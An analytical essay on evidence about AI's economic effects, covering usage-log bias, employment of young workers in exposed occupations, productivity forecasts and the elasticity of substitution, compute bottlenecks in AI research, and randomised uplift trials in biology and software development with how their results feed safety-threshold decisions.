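Usage logs record what people do with AI, so they require less speculation, but they reflect who uses the product. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, point out that computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of US employment but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of conversations through its business channel. They built ten versions of an exposure measure that differed only in which conversations they used, and put each into the same regression on US employment. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure was associated with a 0.12-point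 fall in employment after 2022 in the earliest release of consumer data, and a 0.22-point fall in the latest. Replacing consumer data with business data from the same release reversed the sign every time.

Yin and Ogut then reweighted the logs to match the occupations of the whole workforce. The estimate from Claude data shrank by 93% and was no longer distinguishable from zero, while the estimate from Copilot, whose users are more typical, shrank by 42% and remained significant. The reweighting may overcorrect. Programmers are probably overrepresented partly because AI is unusually good at programming, and reweighting removes that information along with the bias. Yin and Ogut therefore treat the original and reweighted estimates as the ends of a range. A study that bases an employment result on a single platform's logs should at least report the reweighted result too.

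### The gap for young workers

In the best-known employment study built on exposure, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported that employment of young Americans was falling in the most exposed occupations. Their August 2026 revision, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap. Most of the change came from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs.

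The headline gap rose from 13% in the first version to 19%, but that overstates how much it grew. The 13% came from a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm, whereas the 19% is a simple comparison. On the simple measure, the gap was 15% in the July 2025 data, so it has widened by four points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues disclose the switch and prefer the new measure because it needs no modelling choices, though it still depends on the age band, the starting month and the decision to compare two fifths of occupations with the other three fifths. They add in their summary of the revision that the firm-adjusted estimates still have the same direction but have become more sensitive to specification since they improved the data.

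They also publish regressions comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. The table gives the percentage-point difference in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25.

| Occupational traits held constant | Firms tracked since 2018 | Firms tracked since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
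| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Every estimate is negative, but controlling for education shrinks the gap by at least half. With all three controls, the 95% interval for firms tracked since 2018 runs from about −19 to +3, so it no longer excludes zero.

Whether to control for education depends on what the analyst thinks it represents. If something other than AI hurt young graduates after 2022, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic, leaving education out would wrongly attribute that harm to AI. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, education is part of how AI affects work, and controlling for it would hide some of the effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the control as the ends of a range. They also find a gap in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, which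 suggests that education isn't the whole explanation.

Starting the comparison in 2018–2019 instead of November 2022 changes the result little. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on unexposed ones by mid-2020, early in the pandemic, and have since lost about 30. An analyst who started at that peak would report a 30-point fall, while one who started in 2018–2019 would report about 17. The fall from the pre-pandemic level is fairly good evidence that the gap is not only a return to normal after the pandemic. It doesn't rule out a slower decline that began before ChatGPT, which other researchers have reported for AI-exposed jobs.

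The choice of data matters more. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP records but 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey (interval −5.5 to +1.1). Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revised population weights in the survey. Their ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and includes only firms present throughout the period. The national gap is therefore probably smaller than 19%.

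The result held up under five other exposure measures, with young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth falling by 10 to 13% on each. This offers limited reassurance, because exposure measures agree mainly on the difference between physical and other work, so any trouble specific to young office workers could produce the same pattern. The declines were also concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude instead of working on them with it, which is more telling but relies on one platform's logs.

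### Why other studies found little effect

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies cover different workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a project directed by Brynjolfsson, lists several studies that found little or no effect, including two from the Budget Lab at Yale and one by Eckhardt and Goldschlag. These studies looked at employment as a whole, and the ADP data also show little effect at that level. Across all ages, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed.

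A large gap among young workers is hard to see in total employment because they are such a small group. People aged 22 to 25 make up 7.4% of the Lab's sample, and about 57% of them worked in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations. A 19% shortfall among those exposed young workers is about 0.8% of all employment (0.074 × 0.57 × 0.19), spread over three and a half years. The monthly government survey the Budget Lab used is too small to track narrow groups by age and occupation reliably, so a study based on it could easily miss such a gap.

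Other studies compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, instead of tracking exposed occupations. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted AI. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard saw the same age pattern as Brynjolfsson and colleagues, but it was unrelated to whether employers encouraged the use of AI. The Danish result counts against the AI explanation, because firms that use AI more should show larger effects if AI were the cause. It isn't decisive, since workers may use AI without encouragement and firms may stop hiring in anticipation of AI they don't yet have.

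Studies of companies that adopted AI are easy to confuse with studies of occupations exposed to it. In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that American companies that adopted AI cut hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds by 13%. The age band suggests that this figure comes from the first version of the ADP study. If so, it describes employment in exposed occupations, whether or not the employer used AI.

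The most direct challenge comes from *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026), which used data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. In all four countries, the share of new hires going to junior workers fell by roughly 8 to 11 percentage points from its 2019 level (Fortune, 2026). Lambert and Schindler argue that it is premature to blame AI, because the occupations most exposed to it are largely the ones that moved to working from home. They found that remote work explained the decline in exposed jobs.

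Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied by adding Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work to their analysis, which only reduced the gap from 17.9 to 15.2 points. They also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as ADP data allowed, and AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share of new hires. The disagreement therefore likely arises because Lambert and Schindler use professional profiles from social media and job postings instead of payroll records, and because they define junior workers by role instead of age. In their September 2026 version, posted after this reply, Lambert and Schindler still call the verdict against AI premature.

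British vacancy data are closer to Lambert and Schindler's account. Henseke and colleagues found that new postings fell in more exposed occupations after 2022, whichever of their nine models rated the exposure. When they allowed a separate trend for occupations suited to remote work, the estimate became positive and significant for seven models and slightly negative for two. Their pay estimate was much steadier. The pay advantage of more exposed occupations narrowed under all nine models, but it had started to narrow before ChatGPT's release.

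The overlap between AI exposure and remote work limits what any of these data sets can show. In the ADP study, only two of the occupations that people can do from home are in the fifth least exposed to AI, and few of the occupations that people can't do from home are in the most exposed fifth. Estimates that separate AI from remote work therefore depend on a few unusual occupations, such as bank teller and receptionist, that are exposed to AI but hard to do from home.

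## From exposed tasks to productivity and growth

Most forecasters convert a count of exposed jobs into an estimate of how much more the economy will produce by multiplying a few percentages together, a method that Haskel and Corrado call "task accounting". They cite a review in which the predicted boost to annual labour productivity growth ranged from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points. Over ten years, that would mean anywhere from about 1% to about 40% more output per hour of work.

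### Acemoglu's four factors

The method relies on Hulten's theorem, a result in economics about how small savings add up. If firms save 10% on work that makes up 5% of GDP, the productivity of the whole economy rises by about 0.5%. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI:

productivity gain over ten years = exposed share × profitable share × labour cost saving × labour share

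The exposed share is the part of GDP that comes from tasks AI could speed up. The profitable share is the part of those tasks for which AI will be worth paying for within the ten years. The last factor is there because AI saves only the labour cost of a task, and labour accounts for a little over half of the total. With Acemoglu's values, the calculation is:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0070, or 0.7%

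The 19.9% comes from the Eloundou ratings, the 23% from a study of computer vision, and the 27% from the average of two experiments, one on writing and one on customer service. Acemoglu then lowered the result to under 0.55%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn and the savings on harder tasks will probably be smaller.

Readers often get the units wrong. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) explained that the figure is a total for the decade, so the yearly gain is about 0.07 percentage points. The figure also measures total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to labour and capital combined. Labour productivity rises by more, because firms invest in response. Dividing the yearly TFP gain by the labour share gives about 0.12 points a year, the lowest figure in Haskel and Corrado's range.

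### Which factor carries the gap

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different values into the same formula and got a gain of 0.68 percentage points a year. This is nearly ten times as large as Acemoglu's 0.70, which is a total over ten years. The table shows the effect of changing Acemoglu's values to theirs one at a time.

| Change to Acemoglu's calculation | TFP gain over ten years | Ratio to 0.70% |
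|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70% | 1 |
| Exposed share of 60% | 2.1% | 3.0 |
| Profitable share of 50% | 1.5% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saving of 40% | 1.0% | 1.5 |
| All three | 6.8% | 9.7 |

Exposure makes the most difference. It adds 1.4 percentage points if the analyst changes it first and 4.6 if the analyst changes it last. The ratios are the same in any order, so they are better for comparing factors.

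Aghion and Bunel's 60% is the most doubtful of the three values. It is based on a measure of the abilities that jobs require, which fits poorly into a formula about savings on individual tasks. Their 50% is easier to defend. The computer vision study found AI worthwhile for 23% of tasks at the prices of the time, and Acemoglu's calculation keeps that share fixed for a decade. If computing costs fall by 22% a year, the share reaches about half within ten years, and if they halve every year, it reaches about 80%. For the 40% saving, Aghion and Bunel add a third experiment, on programmers, which Acemoglu had left out because its task was too narrow. They also treat a productivity gain as an equal cost saving. A worker who gets 40% more done per hour spends only 29% less time on each task, and a 29% saving would lower the estimate from 0.68 to 0.49 points.

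Aghion and Bunel also give a range for each of the three disputed factors, and together these ranges imply anything from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. Acemoglu's values are at or near the bottom of all three ranges. Two of the three values in Aghion and Bunel's own central estimate are at or near the top, so that estimate isn't in the middle either. Using the midpoint of every range gives 0.43 points a year.

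The largest factor in the gap between Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs (2024) is instead the share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate. Goldman assumed that AI would eventually automate 25% of all work tasks, compared with Acemoglu's 4.6% (0.199 × 0.23), and estimated a TFP gain of 9.2%. Its economist Joseph Briggs broke down the 8.7-point gap between that estimate and Acemoglu's adjusted one, averaging over two orderings to reduce the problem described above. The profitable share accounted for 4.3 points and exposure for only 0.3, since Acemoglu's exposed share is close to Goldman's 25%. New tasks and workers' moves into new jobs accounted for 2.4 points, and the rest came from larger savings and higher output among workers who keep their jobs.

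Part of this gap comes from timing. Goldman's 9.2% corresponds to a 15% rise in labour productivity once firms have fully adopted AI. That is 1.5 points a year if spread over ten years, or 0.5 if spread over 30. For its own growth forecast, Goldman assumed slower adoption, which implied that AI would raise GDP by 6.1% by 2034, compared with 0.9% on Acemoglu's estimates. Goldman's figure for 2034 is therefore about seven times Acemoglu's, while its 15% for full adoption is about 17 times his 0.9%.

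A forecast can assume high exposure and still predict a small gain. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) estimated for the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI could substantially affect 40% of GDP, twice Acemoglu's share, but would raise productivity and GDP by only 1.5% by 2035. Acemoglu's formula gives almost the same result, 1.4%, if exposure is set to 40% and the other inputs stay the same.

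The saving per task explains most of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Anthropic's. In November 2025, Anthropic had Claude estimate how long the work in 100,000 of its conversations would have taken without AI. The average estimated saving was 80%. If the whole economy adopts AI of that quality within ten years, this implies an extra 1.8 points of labour productivity growth a year, or about 1.1 points of TFP. *AI Economics*, a personal blog post from 2026, attributes the entire gap to the saving per task, but adoption also plays a part. Anthropic measures savings by the logarithm of the speed-up, so an 80% saving, which makes work five times as fast, counts as 1.61. That is six times Acemoglu's 0.27. A total gain of 18% over the decade then implies that AI affects about 11% of the wage bill, more than twice Acemoglu's 4.6%.

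The 80% time saving is probably too high for finished work. Claude had no data on the time people spent checking and correcting its answers after a conversation ended. Anthropic notes that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and that in one trial the work took longer with AI. Those trials mostly tested older models. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the usual productivity gain at 20 to 60% in controlled trials and 15 to 30% in field experiments, so the type of study an analyst uses can change the forecast by a factor of two.

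### Forecasts built another way

Acemoglu's calculation covers only savings on work that people already do, so no change to his four numbers can reproduce forecasts that also count other gains. Goldman adds the new tasks and products that AI will make possible, and Briggs cites research showing that 60% of workers today are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. This is good evidence that new work matters in the long run, but weaker evidence about the next ten years, because those occupations appeared over about 80 years.

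Aghion and Bunel also tried a method that doesn't involve tasks. If AI raises productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, the gain is 1.3 percentage points a year, and if it matches computers in the US around 2000, the gain is 0.8. The analyst still has to choose what to compare each productivity boom with. Aghion and Bunel subtracted the growth rate of the period before the boom. Using the period after it instead, with the figures in their charts, would have given 1.7 and 1.2.

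A third approach starts from investment. According to the research institute MS2Discovery, which hosted his lecture, Haskel projected AI's contribution from recent spending on software, data and other intangible assets. His central estimate was up to 1 point a year in the US and about 0.3 in Europe. *Miracle or Myth?*, by OECD researchers, keeps the task-based method but adds a model of how industries buy from and sell to each other. It reports gains of 0.4 to 0.9 points in labour productivity. Several of these methods give a figure near 1 point for the US, which is notable because they share few assumptions.

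None of these estimates includes gains from AI speeding up research. Savings on existing work raise the level of output, but growth returns to its old rate once every firm has adopted the technology. If AI also speeds up the discovery of new ideas, it could raise the growth rate permanently. Aghion and Bunel consider this effect important but too uncertain to quantify. Its potential size depends on whether the parts of research that AI does not speed up hold back the rest.

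### The elasticity of substitution

Forecasters model such bottlenecks with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The usual formula has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). For two inputs, X and Z, output is:

Y = (*a*X^ρ + (1 − *a*)Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight *a* sets how much X matters relative to Z. Suppose the two have equal weights and both start at 1, so output is 1. Then Z rises to 100 while X stays the same. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 2. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and output is (0.5 + 5)², or about 30. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, in which output here is the square root of XZ.

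| Elasticity σ | Output when Z is 100 | Highest possible output, however large Z gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the term with Z shrinks towards zero as Z grows, and X alone limits output. Anthropic gives the example of a home inspector who writes reports faster with AI but still has to drive to every house. Once the reports take almost no time, speeding them up further barely helps. But when σ is 0.9, output can still rise 512-fold, so showing that σ is below 1 doesn't show that the bottleneck will matter soon.

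Growth models traditionally set σ to 1. This is convenient but, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain, it fixes the shares of income that go to labour and capital, whatever happens to technology. Economists moved to the CES formula partly because labour's share has fallen in many rich countries since the 1980s.

The elasticity (σ) also affects how much speeding up a task raises output. Suppose a task takes up a tenth of the working day and AI makes it five times as fast. If every unit of output needs the same amount of each task (σ = 0), the worker produces 8.7% more (1/0.92). If σ is 1, the worker produces 17.5% more (5^0.1). Anthropic assumes σ is 1 when it uses logarithms.

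In January 2026, Anthropic tested the effect of changing that assumption and several others. It used a million conversations with Claude and a million records from its API, the interface that businesses use. The ranges below cover the results from both datasets.

| Assumptions | Extra labour productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|
| Standard: σ of 1 between tasks in a job | 1.8 |
| σ of 1.5 | 2.2–2.6 |
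| σ of 0.5 | 0.7–0.9 |
| Standard, reduced for tasks Claude fails | 1.0–1.2 |
| σ of 0.5, reduced for tasks Claude fails | 0.6–0.8 |
| Standard, but keeping rare tasks | About 5 |

The largest change comes from a data cut-off, disclosed in an endnote, which affects the estimate more than any of the elasticities Anthropic reports. The standard analysis ignores any task that appears fewer than 200 times in the million conversations. If it counted every task that appears at least 15 times, the estimate would be about 5 points. Anthropic chose 200 because it reproduces the 1.8 from November, so the match between the two reports isn't independent confirmation. Some cut-off is sensible, since 15 conversations in a million are little evidence that a whole occupation could use AI for a task, but the data don't determine where it should be.

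Forecasts of research speed are even more sensitive to the elasticity because they assume much larger increases in one input. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines cognitive labour with physical labour and equipment using an elasticity of 1, and suggests a weight of 0.7 for cognitive labour based on labour's share of research spending. A hundredfold rise in cognitive labour then raises research effort 25-fold (100^0.7). With the same weights and an elasticity of 0.5, research effort would rise only 3.3-fold.

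A scarce input can stay scarce for a long time. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an illustrative calculation in which AI fully automates cognitive work after about 11.5 years but physical work only after about 92. Between those dates, workers receive roughly half of all income because the economy still needs them for physical tasks.

### Compute and researchers at AI companies

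Whether AI could speed up its own development without more computing power (compute) depends on the same question. Better AI systems could do the work of more and more researchers, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far researchers' work and compute can replace each other. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the price of compute and the amount used.

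Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period. If a company can easily replace one with the other, it should have bought far more compute per employee:

compute per employee = constant × (wage / price of compute)^σ

In this first specification, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58. This means that when wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use six times as much compute per employee. Labour and compute would then be good substitutes.

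In the second specification, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive even as compute got cheaper, because the models grew so quickly. Whitfill and Wu therefore added training compute as a control, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

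To see what each result implies, Whitfill and Wu model the improvement of algorithms as:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, θ is a constant and F is research effort, a CES combination of labour and compute. The exponent φ shows how past progress affects further progress, and λ allows for wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same hardware, which raises F. If σ is above 1, F can keep rising and progress becomes explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1, which is possible according to earlier research. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of compute limits F, and progress becomes explosive only if φ alone is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could have caused the same explosion.

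The first result is less secure than it looks. Whitfill and Wu say it survived all their checks, but the estimate fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. The second figure is below the threshold of 1, though its margin of error includes 1.

The second result was steadier, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Training compute is therefore on both sides of the second regression, as a control and, divided by three, as part of the outcome. The assumption also means that every company could run the same number of large experiments every year, although that number was supposed to vary. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the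 ratio has changed.

Both estimates also come from a period when compute grew much faster than the number of researchers. If AI takes over research, labour will become plentiful and compute scarce, and the elasticity may differ. The study is therefore better evidence of how much the estimate depends on the specification than of the elasticity's true value.

More recent work has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu but leaves compute bottlenecks out of its model, and assumes that the tasks within research have an elasticity below 1. Even then, a bottleneck can weaken over time if AI learns to do the tasks that were holding research back. In the CES example with an elasticity of 0.5, the limit on output is 1/*a*, where *a* is the weight of the scarce input, so reducing *a* from a half to a quarter doubles the limit from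 2 to 4. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. AI cannot automate compute the way it automates tasks, but it could get more out of each experiment, for instance by learning to predict large training runs from small ones, a skill that Whitfill and Wu's model holds constant.

### The case for low and high estimates

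The main arguments for a low estimate are bottlenecks and slow adoption. Employers gain little from faster drafts if someone still has to check them, meet the client or do the physical work. Adoption can also be slow. According to Aghion and Bunel, electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity because factories had to be reorganised around it. The early evidence on AI is consistent with these arguments. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the economy, although two specific uses showed gains of about 30%.

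The case for a high estimate is that the low ones leave out progress in AI. Acemoglu took his estimate of savings from experiments with early tools, and he estimated the share of tasks where AI is profitable by assuming that it never gets cheaper. AI has improved greatly since then, as the rise in Remote Labor Index scores shows. Even Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 points is based on models as they were in 2025, and it leaves out new tasks and faster research. So Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points now looks too low, but a forecast that assumes universal adoption within ten years could easily be too high.

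Distinguishing between the two will take several years of productivity data. Brynjolfsson puts US productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the past decade, The Decoder reports. He sees this as the start of an AI boom, but Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, sees no sign of AI in the data. Brynjolfsson's case relies partly on a revision that cut the estimated number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, according to Fortune (2026). If fewer workers produce the same output, productivity is higher, whatever the cause. One year of strong growth is weak evidence, but several in a row would be hard to reconcile with Acemoglu's figure. Weak growth would be less informative, because Brynjolfsson also argues that new technologies raise measured productivity only after companies have reorganised.

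Governments already rely on estimates of AI's effect on productivity. The US Congressional Budget Office added an AI adjustment to its productivity forecast in February 2026. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* estimates that federal borrowing could be about $2.2 trillion higher over a decade if the recent productivity gains turn out to be temporary.

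Data on the individual factors could settle the question earlier. If surveys show that firms profitably use AI for well over 4.6% of work tasks before the early 2030s, Acemoglu's estimate of adoption is too low. Records of how workers spend their time would help estimate the elasticity, σ. When AI speeds up a task, that task's share of the working day should shrink if σ is below 1 and grow if σ is above 1, provided nothing else about the job changes. For AI research, the most useful data would be each company's actual yearly split of compute between research and training. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials, which could measure the value of compute by varying how much researchers get, rather than inferring it from prices.

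## Trials with people and verdicts on safety thresholds

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign access to AI, so the two groups differ at the start only by chance. The trial can therefore show what would have happened without AI, which usage logs and price data can't. But the researchers still choose who takes part, how long participants have, which outcome counts most, whom to exclude and how to adjust for testing many outcomes. If the trial concerns a dangerous ability, someone then has to turn the result into a verdict on a model.

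### OpenAI's biology study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), an early example, tested whether GPT-4 helped people find out how to make a biological weapon. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Everyone did five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a threat, and the expert graders did not know which answers had involved AI.

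GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and by 0.25 among the students. OpenAI reported that neither gain was statistically significant, but this result depended on a correction for multiple tests. Five outcome measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 0.05 threshold would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, in this case lowering it to 0.001. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

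The Bonferroni correction made the test of accuracy stricter with every extra measure, even those that matter far less for safety than accuracy does, such as how difficult participants found the tasks. The correction is also harsher than necessary when outcomes overlap, as accuracy and completeness probably do. It also makes real effects easier to miss. If GPT-4 truly raised scores by 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a large effect, a test with 25 people in each arm would detect it about 87% of the time at a threshold of 0.05, but only about 35% of the time at 0.001.

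The argument for the correction is that a critic who singles out total accuracy after seeing that it passes is choosing the outcome based on the results, a problem known as the garden of forking paths. If the biologists had become faster instead of more accurate, the same critic could have called speed the outcome that matters. Researchers can avoid the dispute by naming one main outcome before the trial, because a single test needs no correction.

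OpenAI warned against relying on statistical significance here. Statistical conventions mostly protect against false positives, but in a safety test a false negative may do far more harm, since it could lead a developer to release a dangerous model without safeguards. The study was also too small to detect anything but very large effects, partly because each additional participant would have learned something dangerous. Sessions lasted up to five hours, and only two of the 100 participants failed to finish, so the time limit probably had little effect.

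Readers drew opposite conclusions from the result. A forum post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, while DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024) saw "some reason for caution after all". OpenAI's summary, "at most a mild uplift", fits the data better than the forum title does, because the study found gains that were not statistically significant.

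### Novices in a laboratory

Finding instructions is easier than carrying them out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. All had internet access, and 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

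| Analysis | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, everyone | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | p = 0.759 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | p = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | p = 0.025 |
| A typical task, Bayesian model | | | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The second and third rows differ only in whom the analysts counted. Regular attenders are the better stand-in for a determined attacker. However, AI could have affected who kept coming after randomisation, so the two groups might no longer be comparable. There is little sign of that here, because counting only regular attenders removed 13 people from the AI group and 12 from the other, and two of those removed from each group had succeeded at growing cells.

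Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four individual tasks, reasoning that each is a distinct skill. With a Bonferroni correction, the threshold would have been 0.0125, and neither cell-growing result would have passed. They also used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit from AI and roughly halves the p-value. Both choices are defensible, but "significant" means something different here than in OpenAI's study.

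Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome and the one-sided test before the trial began, and a full analysis plan before they learned who had used AI. Between the two registrations, they replaced the planned statistical test with one that suits small counts. They also lowered the standard for virus production to a fifth of its original level because participants had been given too little material to reach it. The results could not have guided either change, since the analysts didn't yet know which group anyone was in. The Bayesian analysis came after the results. It pools all five tasks, which gives a more precise estimate but assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related.

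The main result is uninformative because only nine people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Readers who look only at the main outcome will conclude that AI made no difference, but the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, so those interested in partial progress may conclude that more novices would finish with more time or better models. The 21 of 22 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones, which makes the comparisons far from independent. Within the AI group, heavier users did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The most reasonable reading is that AI from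 mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help. The trial provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues caution against using it as a worst-case estimate.

### Developers who don't want to work without AI

METR's first trial of software developers ran from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed their planned tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39% longer). The result attracted attention because it contradicted what many people expected of AI tools, but it covered only one group of developers and the tools of early 2025.

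METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time, METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the newcomers (15% shorter to 9% longer). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved.

The reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who did, 30 to 50% told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Randomisation makes the tasks done with AI comparable to those done without it, but only among the tasks that developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time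 on six of them and 70% on the other four. The average saving is 34%, but if the developer submits only the six, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of only 10%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people further. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who ran several AI agents at once couldn't easily say how long each task had taken. These problems don't all bias the estimate in the same direction, so correcting it by adding a few points would be a mistake.

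METR has considered running shorter trials with higher pay, giving developers fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. Fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding tasks that suit AI, but developers would no longer be working on tasks they chose themselves. Assigning each developer to one condition would also prevent this withholding, but it would make AI enthusiasts even harder to recruit.

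The estimated benefit of AI also depends on which outcome is measured. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) distinguished between "speed", the difference in how long tasks take, and "value", how much more useful the work is. If AI lets someone build in ten minutes a chart that would have taken five hours, the task is 30 times faster. But if the chart wasn't worth five hours, the person wouldn't have made it without AI, and the gain in value is much smaller. Speed can also understate the benefit if AI lets people take on more valuable work.

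### What "no significant effect" leaves open

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a dangerous one. In the laboratory trial, the 95% interval for the main outcome ran from 0.24 to 2.62 times the completion rate without AI. This range includes 1, which means no difference between the groups, but an effect at the upper end would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

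Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it at least doubles novices' success rate. The trial would rule the capability in if the whole interval lay above 2, and rule it out if the whole interval lay below 2. The actual interval includes 2, so the verdict depends on the developer's default. If the developer treats a model as safe until someone rules the capability in, it can release the model without extra safeguards. If it treats the model as dangerous until someone rules the capability out, it has to add safeguards, even though the data are the same. The first policy also rewards weak trials, because a smaller trial has a wider interval and is less likely to show that a model is dangerous.

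Ruling out is usually harder. A single convincing demonstration can show that a model has an ability, while a failed attempt may only mean that the testers elicited it poorly. Trials with people also need large samples. If 6.6% of novices succeeded with or without AI, researchers would need roughly 460 people in each group, six times as many as in the laboratory trial, for an 80% chance of getting an interval entirely below 2. A trial with an easier main outcome would need far fewer people, but that outcome would be further from the harm the trial is meant to measure.

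Developers have therefore looked for cheaper ways to establish that risk is low. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes three. A relative assessment checks whether a new model is weaker than one already judged safe, which works only if the earlier judgment was right. A bottleneck assessment checks whether the model lacks some skill that an attacker would need. In a threat simulation, people attempt a large part of the attack with and without the model, much as the novices did.

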